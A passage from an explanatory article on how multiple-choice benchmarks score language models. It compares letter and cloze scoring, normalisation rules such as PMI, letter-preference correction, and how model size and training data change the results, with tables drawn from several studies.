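**Estimating the preference and dividing it out.** Zheng and colleagues designed PriDe to avoid most of the extra runs. It assumes that

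observed probability of a letter ∝ preference for the letter × probability of the option beside it

which is the earlier sum written with probabilities. The program runs a small sample of the questions, say 5%, in all cyclic orders. For each letter it averages the log-probabilities over these orders, so that the options cancel out and the preference remains. It then averages the estimates over the sample. The other questions need only one run each, after which the program divides each letter's probability by the estimated preference.

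Suppose the estimate is 60% for A, 20% for B and 10% each for C and D, and a model gives the letters 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% on some question. Dividing the model's probabilities by the estimates gives 0.83, 1.5, 1 and 1, so the answer changes from A to B. With four options, the procedure takes 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 = 1.15 runs per question. Zheng and colleagues found an average gain of 1.2 points on MMLU across their models, and Ok and colleagues found an average gain of 0.5 points across their models and benchmarks.

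One way to estimate a model's letter preference is to calibrate with an empty question. The program replaces the question and options with a placeholder such as "N/A" and treats the resulting letter probabilities as the preference. This takes only one extra run for the whole test. But a model may respond differently to an empty prompt than to a real one, and Ok and colleagues cite research on text classification in which such estimates did harm. They tested a related method, batch calibration, which averages the letter probabilities over real questions instead. It gained 0.5 points, the same as PriDe.

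Averaging gains much more than dividing, probably because the real preference varies between questions and PriDe applies the same one to all of them. In experiments by Ok and colleagues, PriDe narrowed the average gap between the best and worst position of the correct answer from 16.7 to 9.6 points but left the flip rate unchanged. Asking each question in a given order and its reverse, then multiplying the two probabilities, narrowed the gap to 8.2 points, removed about a third of the flips and raised accuracy by 2.8 points. But the share of questions on which models chose the same wrong option in every order rose by 6.2 points, so many unstable answers had become stable and wrong.

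### When there is something to recover

Khan and colleagues also damaged their two models in a controlled way, by rounding the parameters from 16 bits each to 4 or 3. People do this to save memory, though usually with better methods than this simple rounding.

| Model | Bits | Most frequent letter | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, four orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16 | D (40%) | 49.4% | 54.8% |
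| Qwen3-0.6B | 4 | A (78%) | 35.1% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3 | A (87%) | 25.4% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16 | A (29%) | 67.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | B (37%) | 61.8% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3 | A (72%) | 26.6% | 28.0% |

The 4-bit and 3-bit versions of the smaller model both answer A most of the time, but averaging recovers almost 13 points for one and practically nothing for the other.

For example, one question given to the 4-bit version asks what would be most useful at home during a power failure, and the correct option is flashlights and extra batteries. The model answered A in all four cyclic orders, whichever option was listed there. Yet when Khan and colleagues averaged each option's probability across the four orders, the flashlights came first with 38%, ahead of 24% for the runner-up. The model had given the flashlights extra probability, but not enough to outweigh its preference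 for A when they were listed under another letter.

The 3-bit version has hardly any such signal left. If the evidence is equal for all options, subtracting the preference leaves a four-way tie, and breaking it at random gives 25% accuracy. Reordering the options can't help, because no run adds any information. The result doesn't show whether the rounding destroyed the knowledge, the binding or both.

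The 1-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which could not match a text fragment to its copy, had the same problem without any rounding. But a chance-level score doesn't always mean a model has this problem. Zheng and colleagues found that Falcon-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 24.7% on MMLU, and that cyclic averaging raised its score to 33.3%. If averaging leaves a model at chance, the evaluator has to test its knowledge without letters.

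## Scoring the text of each answer

Cloze scoring suits a base model because the task is to continue a text. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the format with a man who puts bread in a toaster and pushes the lever down. The text stops at "Moments later, he", and the possible endings include taking out the toasted bread and watering the garden. A model trained on enough ordinary prose will give the toast ending a higher probability, without having to recognize that this is a test.

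But the probability of a text depends on its wording as well as on whether it is true. Unlike the letters A to D, which are each one token long, answer texts differ in length, in how common their words are, and in how many other ways there are to say the same thing. Any of these differences can make a wrong answer more probable than the right one, so cloze scoring avoids binding errors but introduces errors caused by wording.

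### Four rules for comparing answers

Normalisation is an attempt to correct for these differences. Gu and colleagues distinguish four rules, counting no correction at all as one of them. Here *a* is the answer text, *q* is the prompt with the question, and ln is the natural logarithm:

| Rule | Score of an answer |
|---|---|
| No normalisation | ln P(*a* given *q*) |
| Per token | ln P(*a* given *q*) / number of tokens in *a* |
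| Per character | ln P(*a* given *q*) / number of characters in *a* |
| Pointwise mutual information (PMI) | ln P(*a* given *q*) − ln P(*a* given "Answer:") |

The last term in the PMI rule is the log-probability of the same answer text when the prompt is only the word "Answer:". It measures how likely the wording is regardless of the question.

An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the question is what to sit in if you want jets of water to massage your back, and the correct answer is "a whirlpool bath". A model assigns these values:

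| Answer | Log-probability | Tokens | Characters | Log-probability without the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a bathtub | −4 | 2 | 10 | −5 |
| a whirlpool bath | −6 | 4 | 17 | −12 |
| very hot running water in a tub | −7 | 8 | 32 | −7.5 |

The character counts include the space before the answer. The four rules give these scores, and the highest score in each column wins:

| Answer | No normalisation | Per token | Per character | PMI |
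|---|---|---|---|---|
| a bathtub | −4 | −2.00 | −0.40 | 1.0 |
| a whirlpool bath | −6 | −1.50 | −0.35 | 6.0 |
| very hot running water in a tub | −7 | −0.88 | −0.22 | 0.5 |

Without normalisation, the model's answer is the bathtub, which is short and common. Both length rules pick the running water, and only PMI picks the whirlpool bath. The model and its probabilities are the same in all four columns.

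The length rules go wrong here because they favor answers with predictable words. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the logarithm of a typical token's probability. That probability is about 14% for "a bathtub" and 42% for the running water. After "very hot running", the word "water" is easy to guess, and such words raise the average whether or not the answer is right.

PMI measures how much the question raises the probability of an answer. The question makes "a whirlpool bath" about 400 times (*e*⁶) as likely, while the other two answers become less than three times as likely. PMI divides out a preference for a wording, much as PriDe divides out a preference for a letter. PMI can also fail. If "a whirlpool bath" had a log-probability of −6.5 without the question, its PMI would be only 0.5, and the bathtub answer would score highest.

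The two length rules usually give the same result. Supporters of counting characters argue that the number of tokens depends on how a particular model splits up text. Gu and colleagues reply that this hardly matters, because the program only ranks answers within one model. They also point out that counting characters has an odd effect on yes/no questions. Suppose a model gives "no" a log-probability of −1.0 and "yes" −1.2. With the leading space, "no" has three characters and "yes" has four, so the scores become −0.33 and −0.30, and "yes" wins only because it has one more letter.

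Test-writers can make the choice of scoring rule less important by keeping the options similar in length. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge in more than 100 languages, scores base models per byte (a unit of computer storage). Where a language had enough questions, it also removed those whose two answers differed in length by more than 25 bytes, after adjusting for how many bytes text in that language takes up.

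### One answer, many wordings

An answer's wording affects its score, as its length does. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model may well favour "bathtub", which is a good answer but not on the list. Because the probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1, any probability assigned to "bathtub" is unavailable for "whirlpool bath", and "puddle" may score higher. Surface form competition means that different wordings of the same answer compete for probability while the program counts only one of them.

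Another of their examples asks for the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 chooses correctly between "USA" and "Canada", but it gives "Canada" the higher probability when the first option reads "U.S. of A." instead. The model obviously has the knowledge, so the error is a format failure.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed PMI as a remedy. Their version replaces the bare "Answer:" with a short phrase suited to the task, such as "because" when the answer is the cause of something. They tested it without worked examples on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of various sizes. These are the results for the GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters:

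| Benchmark | Question left out | No normalisation | Per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 10.0% | 17.2% | 27.2% | 42.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 15.9% | 33.2% | 36.0% | 44.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 21.1% | 21.6% | 25.5% | 30.5% |
| ARC-Easy | 31.6% | 50.4% | 44.7% | 44.7% |
| HellaSwag | 31.1% | 34.5% | 41.4% | 34.2% |

The chance level is 20% for CommonsenseQA, which has five options, and about 25% for the others. For the "question left out" column, the program ignored the question and chose the answer with the most probable wording. This is right only 10% of the time on OpenBookQA, so the wrong answers there tend to have more ordinary wording. That explains how the model could score 17.2% without normalisation, well below chance. With PMI, the same model scored 42.8%, higher than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3's 33.2% without normalisation.

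However, PMI did worse than another rule on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag. In OpenAI's own earlier tests of GPT-3, a similar correction improved the results on only 5 of 17 datasets.

A higher score with PMI does not prove that competing wordings caused the low one. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, looked for a way to measure the competition itself. Measuring it exactly would require a list of every wording of every answer, but the total probability of the listed options gives a limit. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 55% and "puddle" 35%. All other texts together have 10%. Even if that 10% consisted entirely of other words for a puddle, "puddle" would reach only 45%, and the whirlpool bath would still win. In general, competition cannot have changed the result if

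1 − (total probability of the options) < (probability of the first) − (probability of the second)

They applied this test to six models on three benchmarks. For instruction-tuned models that saw the list of options and two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the predictions. But listing the options substantially lowered the accuracy of OPT 30B and GPT-3 Curie (about 6.7 billion parameters), even though both models then put much more probability on the options. Competing wordings were therefore not what had limited their accuracy.

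The test is less useful for cloze scoring. When the model doesn't see the options, their total probability is generally low and the inequality rarely holds, so an evaluator can't rule out competition or show that it did harm. The smallest model in the study was also more than twice the size of a small model.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also object that ranking answers by PMI is mathematically the same as ranking them by the probability of the *question* given the answer. An answer that fits many questions spreads its probability over all of them, so each question gets little. In the bath example, "a bathtub" loses partly because it answers many other questions, and it would have the same disadvantage on a question where it was correct. They found that PMI improves accuracy when the options are hidden, but generally reduces it for models that benefit from seeing them.

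### Which rule works on which test

Gu and colleagues compared the four rules on 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using five worked examples. Their standard, OLMES, then fixes one rule for each benchmark. These are the average scores:

| Benchmark | None | Per token | Per character | PMI | Rule in OLMES | Average loss from fixing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 43.7 | 46.4 | 47.3 | 49.0 | PMI | 0.2 |
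| ARC-Easy | 77.0 | 76.5 | 78.7 | 70.0 | Per character | 0.1 |
| BoolQ | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.8 | 70.5 | None | 1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.6 | 65.3 | 67.6 | 68.4 | PMI | 0.6 |
| HellaSwag | 57.5 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 61.2 | Per character | 0.0 |
| MMLU | 39.5 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 42.2 | Per character | 0.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 33.0 | 44.2 | 42.5 | 54.1 | PMI | 0.0 |
| PIQA | 76.8 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 64.1 | Per character | 0.2 |
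| Social IQa | 51.5 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 53.0 | Per character | 0.1 |

The last column shows how many percentage points the fixed rule loses compared with choosing the best rule for each model. The losses are tiny because the same rule is usually best for a given benchmark, even across models of very different sizes. Per-character scoring was best on HellaSwag for all 15 models, and PMI was best on OpenBookQA for all 15. But no single rule works well on every benchmark. Compared with per-character scoring, PMI gains 11.6 points on OpenBookQA and loses 13.5 on PIQA, a test of practical everyday knowledge.

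Gu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the wording of the options. OpenBookQA, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA tend to have unexpected words or phrases as answers, such as "whirlpool bath" in a CommonsenseQA question.

The tenth benchmark, WinoGrande, is missing from the table because every scoring rule picks the same answer on it. Each question is a sentence with a gap and two candidates to fill it, for example "Ann lent Eve a coat because ___ was cold". The program puts each name in the gap and scores the same ending, "was cold". The scored text has the same length and general likelihood in both cases, so there is nothing to normalise. Holtzman and colleagues similarly reversed COPA, a benchmark about causes and effects, so that the same text was scored after each candidate answer. This removed surface form competition entirely, and all their scoring methods then did well.

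The choice of scoring rule can determine whether a small model appears to know anything. Pythia-1B scored 20.2% on OpenBookQA without normalisation, 30.4% with per-token normalisation and 40.4% with PMI. On ARC-Challenge, its score rose from 26.1%, practically chance, to 31.4%. The much larger Llama 3 70B also gained 22 points from PMI on OpenBookQA, but its uncorrected score of 47.0% was already well above chance.

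A higher score isn't always a better measurement, though. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, normalising by character count raised Pythia-1B's score from 56.6% to 61.1%. Gu and colleagues still chose no normalisation for BoolQ, because they consider the effect of the extra letter in "yes" an accident. Results from Holtzman and colleagues support that choice. When they ranked the answers without the question, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 gave the same answer to every BoolQ item and scored 62.2%. A weak model can therefore approach 62% by favouring the more common answer, so Pythia-1B's higher score isn't evidence that it understood the passages.

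Qian and colleagues judged the rules by whether scores rose during training, were clearly distant from chance, and ranked the models consistently, rather than by the scores themselves. They tested versions of 26 models with 2 billion parameters, saved at different points in training. They then compared setups that differed in only one choice and counted how often each option did better. Dividing by characters did better in 55% of its comparisons, a small advantage. PMI did better in 66% of the comparisons on distance from chance, but only 18% of those on rising scores. PMI may therefore be a reasonable way to find out whether a small model has any ability on a task, but a poor way to follow its progress.

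They found that how the program turns the scores into a result makes a much larger difference. Accuracy counts each item as 0 or 1, so if a model's probability for the correct answer rises from 5% to 20% while a wrong answer stays at 25%, its accuracy does not change. Recording the probability of the correct answer captures this progress, and this method did better in 93% of its comparisons.

### Questions that need the list

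No normalisation rule can replace information that the prompt leaves out. Suppose a question asks for the largest of these animals, and the options are a mouse, a cat, a dog and a horse. A model that doesn't see the list may put most of its probability on "blue whale" or "elephant". Both answers would be sensible, but the program compares only the little probability left for the four options. "A dog" may score highest because people write about dogs more often than about horses.

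Lee and colleagues reproduce an OpenBookQA question that asks which of the following poison harms: a tree, a robot, a house or a car. A reader can choose the tree by elimination, but the most natural answer without the options is probably people or animals.

PMI doesn't work for an option such as "none of the above" either, because it only compares how likely the phrase is with and without the question. It is better to leave such items out or score them another way.

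Leaving out the list of options also matters when wrong options are partly true, because the model can't compare the options. Hybrid scoring makes that comparison possible, and Gu and colleagues report that its scores usually fall between those of the other two formats. This would be expected if some models benefit from the comparison and others have trouble using the list.

### Letters for some tests, text for others

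Lee and colleagues measured how far the better format depends on the test. They ran 22 models with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families, without worked examples. For cloze scoring they divided by the number of tokens. The averages over all models were:

| Benchmark | Letters | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 89.1% | 62.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
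| OpenBookQA | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| WinoGrande | 58.1% | 65.6% |

Models score higher with letters on tests that ask questions, and higher with cloze scoring on tests that ask for a continuation. Lee and colleagues think this is because many exam questions require comparing the options, while the models learned to complete stories in training.

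The setup probably exaggerates the gaps in both directions. Dividing by tokens is a poor rule for OpenBookQA, where PMI scored 10 points higher on average in tests by Gu and colleagues. In the other direction, the lettered version of HellaSwag seems not to have made the task clear to many models. Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter base model, scored 29.2% with letters and no examples. With one worked example it scored 84.5%, ahead of its cloze score of 76.4%. For a model like this, letters do worse on HellaSwag because the example is missing, not because of the kind of task.

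The detailed results include some of the smallest models in current use. In this table, the first number in each pair is the letter score and the second is the cloze score, in percent:

| Benchmark | Llama-3.2-1B, no examples | Llama-3.2-1B, ten examples | Qwen3-0.6B, no examples | Qwen3-0.6B, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 67 / 55 | 38 / 70 | 72 / 50 | 78 / 66 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44 / 35 | 32 / 38 | 52 / 30 | 59 / 36 |
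| MMLU | 42 / 34 | 32 / 38 | 43 / 31 | 49 / 34 |
| HellaSwag | 25 / 63 | 26 / 63 | 26 / 45 | 42 / 45 |

Without examples, both models still did better with letters on all five question tests and with cloze scoring on all three continuation tests. The gap was widest for Llama-3.2-1B on HellaSwag, where its letter score was at chance.

With ten examples, the pattern no longer holds for Llama-3.2-1B, a base model. Its letter score on ARC-Easy fell from 67% to 38% while its cloze score rose to 70%, and cloze scoring now gave the higher score on every benchmark. The examples were drawn at random, so some letters may have been correct more often than others, which can mislead a small model. This imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because Gu and colleagues balanced the correct letters in their five examples and still found cloze scoring at least as good for this model on all ten of their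 benchmarks. Qwen3-0.6B, which is smaller but instruction-tuned, still scored higher with letters on the question tests. The right format for a small model therefore doesn't depend only on the type of test.

### Choosing a format for each question

Since both formats have their uses, Lee and colleagues trained a classifier, a small separate language model, to choose between them for each question. They first labelled the training questions by grammatical rules, assigning cloze scoring to questions that an answer would complete as a sentence and letters to the rest. Choosing formats this way scored an average of 17 points lower on OpenBookQA and 8 points lower on MMLU than using the better format for the whole benchmark.

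They then took the labels from the models' own behaviour, choosing the format in which the model had answered correctly, or more confidently if both were correct. Compared with the better single format, this raised scores by an average of 5.7 points on HellaSwag, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 7.4 on PIQA. Scores on the question tests changed little, with gains below 1 point and a loss of 1.2 points on MMLU. Some gains were much larger for the smallest models, with Qwen3-0.6B rising from about 53% to 81% on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%.

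These gains probably don't reflect hidden knowledge. By Lee and colleagues' description, the classifier receives the question, the options and "the index of the answer", which seems to mean the position of the correct option. Suppose a model always answers A when it sees letters. A classifier that knows the correct position can choose letters whenever the answer is A, which makes the model right every time, and choose cloze scoring for everything else. The expected score is then

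letter score + (1 − letter score) × cloze score

This simple formula comes remarkably close to the published results:

| Model | Benchmark | Letters | Cloze | Formula | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | HellaSwag | 25.1% | 62.7% | 72.1% | 71.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | PIQA | 49.1% | 76.7% | 88.1% | 88.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | HellaSwag | 25.8% | 45.1% | 59.2% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | PIQA | 50.8% | 65.7% | 83.1% | 82.6% |

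The match is looser on WinoGrande, where the formula gives 79.3% for the Llama model and 76.1% for the Qwen model, against published results of 76.4% and 81.2%. Lee and colleagues do not report how often each model chose each letter, so the agreement does not prove the explanation. But the explanation would account for why the large gains appear on the tests where letter scores are near chance. It would also explain why Qwen3-0.6B-Base scored 40.0% on WinoGrande, clearly below chance, with a second classifier that learned from the combined labels of three other models. That classifier may have learned to rely on a letter preference that Qwen3-0.6B-Base doesn't share.

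On Social IQa, which the classifier was not trained on, the average gain was 0.07 points. So far there is good evidence for choosing a format to suit the benchmark and the model, but little for choosing one to suit each question.

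## How the two scores change with model size and training

On question tests, Qwen3-0.6B does better answering with letters and Llama-3.2-1B does better with cloze scoring, so small models don't all need the same format. An awkward format may still generally lower weak models' scores more than strong models' scores. If so, a test in such a format exaggerates the gap between a small and a large model. But weak models might also do badly in every format because they lack the knowledge, or an awkward format might lower all models' scores by about the same amount.

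### Task demands

Child psychologists face a similar problem. Infants of six to nine months can't talk yet, but they look towards an object when someone names it, so a test that requires speech would miss what they understand. Psychologists call such extra requirements *task demands*. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied the idea to language models and predicted that task demands would lower scores more for less capable models.

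They tested 13 base models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Five of the 13 were small. Each of four tasks came in a more demanding and a less demanding form:

| Task | More demanding | Less demanding |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies: continue a pattern in a grid of digits | The model writes the digits | The program compares the probabilities of given answers |
| Puzzles: a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. What does the coat cost? | The model writes the answer | The program compares the correct answer ($1.50) with the tempting one ($3) |
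| Word prediction: the last word of a short passage | The prompt asks which word is most likely to come next | The program looks up the word's probability after the passage |
| Grammar: "had bought that chair" or "had bought that chairs" | The prompt asks which sentence is more correct, 1 or 2 | The program compares the probabilities of the two sentences |

The demanding form of the grammar task is letter scoring with numbers as labels, so it requires symbol binding. Hu and Frank asked each question with the sentences in both orders, so a model that always answers 1 scores 50%.

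The *demand gap* is the score on the less demanding form minus the score on the more demanding one. For word prediction, both scores are log-probabilities. For the other tasks, Hu and Frank converted each accuracy *p* to log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), before subtracting.

The gap tended to shrink as models got larger. The effect of size on the gap was statistically significant for analogies (p = 0.009), grammar (p = 0.046) and word prediction (p = 0.005), but not for the puzzles. (The p-value is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if size made no difference.)

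The two language tasks are better evidence than the other two. A model that knows nothing about prices gets half the puzzles right when it guesses between two answers, and practically none when it has to write the answer. The log odds then differ greatly, although the model has no hidden ability. For Pythia-1B, the gap on the puzzles was infinite because it scored zero in free writing. The grammar task doesn't have this weakness, because guessing gives 50% in both forms, but its p-value is only just below the usual limit of 0.05. Hu and Frank also tried only one wording of each question about language.

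The puzzle results differed because the larger models were much more likely to give the tempting answer than the correct one. The small models were slightly more likely to give the correct answer than the tempting one, but they were most likely to give an answer that was neither. Their choice of $1.50 over $3 is therefore weak evidence of reasoning.

The Pythia family was an exception, whose gap stayed about the same from 1 to 12 billion parameters. On the grammar question, no Pythia or OLMo model of any size scored noticeably above 50%. Hu and Frank suspect that Pythia differs because it was trained on about a tenth as much text as the other families.

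OLMo 7B was also tested at ten stages of its training. On analogies and word prediction, it showed the ability earlier in the less demanding form of the test, and the gap between the two scores changed significantly with training (p = 0.008 and p < 0.0001). The probability of the right last word soon levelled off at a high value when it was read directly from the model, but kept rising for much longer when the model was prompted for the word. The model's size stayed the same throughout, so more training alone can narrow the gap.

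### Fifteen models in both formats

Gu and colleagues measured the equivalent gap for multiple-choice tests by running 15 base models on ten benchmarks with both letter and cloze scoring. On ARC-Challenge, eight of the models scored between 24% and 28% with letters, which is close to chance, and between 31% and 50% with cloze scoring. Llama 3 70B did better with letters, scoring 93.7% compared with 69.0% for cloze scoring, which produced nearly five times as many errors.

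This table shows how the gap changes between these extremes, using average scores over all ten benchmarks for 12 of the models, in order of cloze score. Chance level for the average is about 33%, because some benchmarks have only two or three options.

| Model | Letters | Cloze | Cloze minus letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 33.8% | 49.0% | 15.2 |
| OLMo-1B | 32.3% | 55.1% | 22.8 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 34.2% | 55.4% | 21.2 |
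| Pythia-6.7B | 34.6% | 59.1% | 24.5 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 58.1% | 63.4% | 5.3 |
| OLMo-7B | 36.6% | 65.3% | 28.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 33.8% | 66.9% | 33.1 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 68.9% | 68.0% | −0.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.7% | 68.8% | 13.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7% | 71.0% | −3.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.8% | 71.4% | 3.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.9% | 77.8% | −10.1 |

If format simply hurt the weakest models most, Pythia-1B would have the largest gap. In fact Falcon-7B does, and its gap is more than twice as large. The toy model of letter scoring explains why. If we take the cloze score as *k*, the probability that the model favours the correct answer, then

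cloze − letters = *k* − [*s·k* + (1 − *s*)/*n*] = (1 − *s*) × (*k* − 1/*n*)

where *s* is again the probability of successful binding and *n* the number of options. A model that can't bind at all (*s* = 0) loses all its knowledge above chance, so the more it knows, the more it loses. Pythia-1B has little to lose. Falcon-7B knows much more and can show almost none of it with letters. When *s* gets close to 1, the gap disappears. The formula can't produce the negative gaps of the strongest models, which arise because cloze scoring underestimates what they know.

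This also fits Hu and Frank's results. The gap shrinks when a model's ability to handle the question improves faster than its knowledge, and stays the same when neither changes, as with Pythia and OLMo on grammar. So an awkward format lowers scores most for models that have a good deal of knowledge but can't yet use the format. Many small models are in this position, and several models with 7 billion parameters were in 2024.

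A model's letter score can rise above chance partway through training. Gu and colleagues plotted both scores on MMLU during the training of OLMo-7B-0424, a later version of OLMo-7B. At first, only the cloze score was above chance. After about 400 billion tokens, the letter score began to rise, ending well above the cloze score, which had levelled off. The OLMo 7B that learned to copy colours also changed early in its training.

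Because of this switch, OLMES requires evaluators to run both formats and report the higher score. This is fairer than using one format for every model, but a model's new ability to answer with letters can look like a gain in knowledge. On MMLU, the reported score rose from 40.5% for OLMo-7B (cloze) to 54.4% for OLMo-7B-0424 (letters). The cloze score rose by only 1.9 points, although it had room to rise further, since Llama 3 70B scored 60.7% in that format.

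### Two-billion-parameter models in 2026

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have changed their training data since then. Qian and colleagues ran a newer check on their 26 models of 2 billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish and tested it at 11 points during training. The tests covered 80 tasks in the four languages.

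They also tested three larger models, OLMo 3 7B, Apertus 8B and Prelude 9B, at various stages of training. The table shows how often each option won its comparisons, averaged over the criteria of rising scores, distance from chance and consistent rankings.

| Option | 2B models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze scoring | 76% | 61% |
| Letter scoring | 20% | 38% |
| Probability of the correct answer | 93% | 63% |
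| Accuracy | 6% | 37% |

Cloze scoring is still the better choice for small models early in training. On the criterion of rising scores, letter scoring won 2% of its comparisons among the 2-billion-parameter models, so it was almost no help in telling whether a model was improving. Among the larger models, it won 30%. The win rate for accuracy on the same criterion rose even more, from 9% among the small models to 53% among the larger ones. It overtook the win rate for the probability of the correct answer, which fell from 92% to 44%.

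These changes can't be attributed to size, because the larger models had also trained on far more text. By their last test they had trained on 6 to 15 trillion tokens, at least 60 times as many as the small ones. OLMo-7B-0424's letter score began to rise only after about 400 billion tokens, four times the small models' 100 billion. Qian and colleagues call the differences suggestive, since they had only three larger models. They could compare cloze and letter scoring only in Finnish and Norwegian.

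Their reversed ranking of six Norwegian models is easier to picture as a count of pairs. The rank correlation they used, Kendall's τ, is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

Six models form 15 pairs, so τ = −0.6 means that the two setups ranked 3 pairs in the same order and 12 in the opposite order. MADLAD-400, a collection of web text, fell from first place to last, while two sets of machine-translated text moved from the bottom to the top.

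For small models, Qian and colleagues recommend combining cloze scoring with the probability of the correct answer. Neither setup did this, since one used cloze scoring with accuracy and the other used letters with probability. When Qian and colleagues combined the options that did best on average for each design choice, the resulting setup ranked 6th out of 264, so a developer doesn't have to search all the combinations to find a good one.

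### Small models that can use letters

Model size explains the results of Gu and colleagues less well than it first seems. Five of the eight models at chance on ARC-Challenge have about 7 billion parameters. Gu and colleagues describe the eight as the weakest of the 15, which is true by the average of letter and cloze scores, but that average already counts trouble with letters as weakness. By cloze score alone, StableLM2-1.6B is weaker than three of the five 7-billion-parameter models, yet it scores higher with letters than with cloze scoring on five of the ten benchmarks, including ARC-Challenge (50.6% against 47.3%) and MMLU (40.4% against 37.1%).

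An even smaller model, Qwen2-0.5B, also gets its best score with letters on five benchmarks. Pythia-6.7B, which is 13 times larger, scores near chance with letters on all five.

The amount of training text doesn't explain the differences either. According to Hu and Frank's list of models, OLMo-7B was trained on 2.5 trillion tokens and Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion. In the tests by Gu and colleagues, their cloze averages differ by less than 4 points, but Llama 2 7B leads by 19 points when the answers are letters. OLMo-1B was trained on 3 trillion tokens, more than either, but scores at chance with letters.

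The content of the training text seems to matter more. The two versions of OLMo-7B are the same size and have almost identical cloze scores on CommonsenseQA (70.8% and 70.4%). With letters, the first version scored 20.8%, about the chance level, and the later one, also known as OLMo 1.7, scored 85.8%. Its developers had added instruction data to the training text. The Qwen developers also included instruction data, and the StableLM 2 developers rewrote some of their training data to look more like question answering.

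These details come from *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025), which calls such preparation *training on the test task*. The models are trained on the kind of task in the test but don't see the test questions in advance, so this isn't cheating. But if only some models have had this training, we can no longer tell from their scores which has more knowledge.

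### The same practice for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided them at November 2023, around when developers began to report training on task-like data. To compare old and new models fairly, they estimated the computation spent on training each one, as 6 × parameters × training tokens, and fitted the formula

accuracy = α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ × *N* + chance level

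Here *C* is the computation, and *c* is the point on the same logarithmic scale below which models score at chance. α is the slope above that point. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the advantage of a newer model over an older one that used the same amount of computation.

On MMLU with letters, the newer models' advantage was 7 points. The researchers then trained every model on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions, taken from the training sets of other benchmarks, and tested them again. The advantage fell to half a point, which is not statistically significant. The newer models gained little from this training, while many of the older ones rose from chance to well above it.

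The practice questions could also have taught the older models some facts. A second experiment makes this an unlikely explanation, because it changed only the questions' format:

| Benchmark | Advantage of newer models, cloze | Advantage of newer models, letters |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points |
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 6.8 points |

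None of the advantages with cloze scoring are statistically significant. Newer models' lead came from being better at answering lettered questions. If they had known more or had memorized the test questions, they would presumably have done better in both formats.

They also found a 19-point lead on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems that models answer in writing, and this lead also disappeared after practice. The conclusion is less secure here because the practice data, about 600,000 mathematics examples, was enough to teach some mathematics as well as the form of the task. GSM8K has no cloze version that could separate the two effects.

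Practice also changes which models seem worth enlarging. Without it, every Pythia model scored at chance on MMLU, so a developer might have concluded that larger Pythia models know no more than smaller ones. After practice, their scores rose with computation along about the same line as those of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. Pythia's training text was a curated collection that probably contained few test-like questions. This may explain the exception in Hu and Frank's results better than the amount of text does, although nobody has tested the two explanations against each other on their tasks.

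Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then varied the amount of practice for the older models and recorded the point at which MMLU scores leave the chance level:

| Practice questions | Computation needed (arithmetic operations) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |

The first value is roughly the computation used to train the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, and the last is roughly the computation used to train the one with 0.41 billion. So on this evidence, a model with less than half a billion parameters can learn to use letters if it is trained on enough questions. For models that stay at chance even after 64,000 questions, the table can't show whether they still lack this skill or have too little knowledge.

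Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warn that models need substantial further training on practice data before they can be compared fairly, and that suitable data doesn't exist for every task. For multiple-choice tests of knowledge, they therefore also recommend cloze scoring, which requires no training and gives a smoother relation between computation and score.

### Sudden jumps and gradual gains

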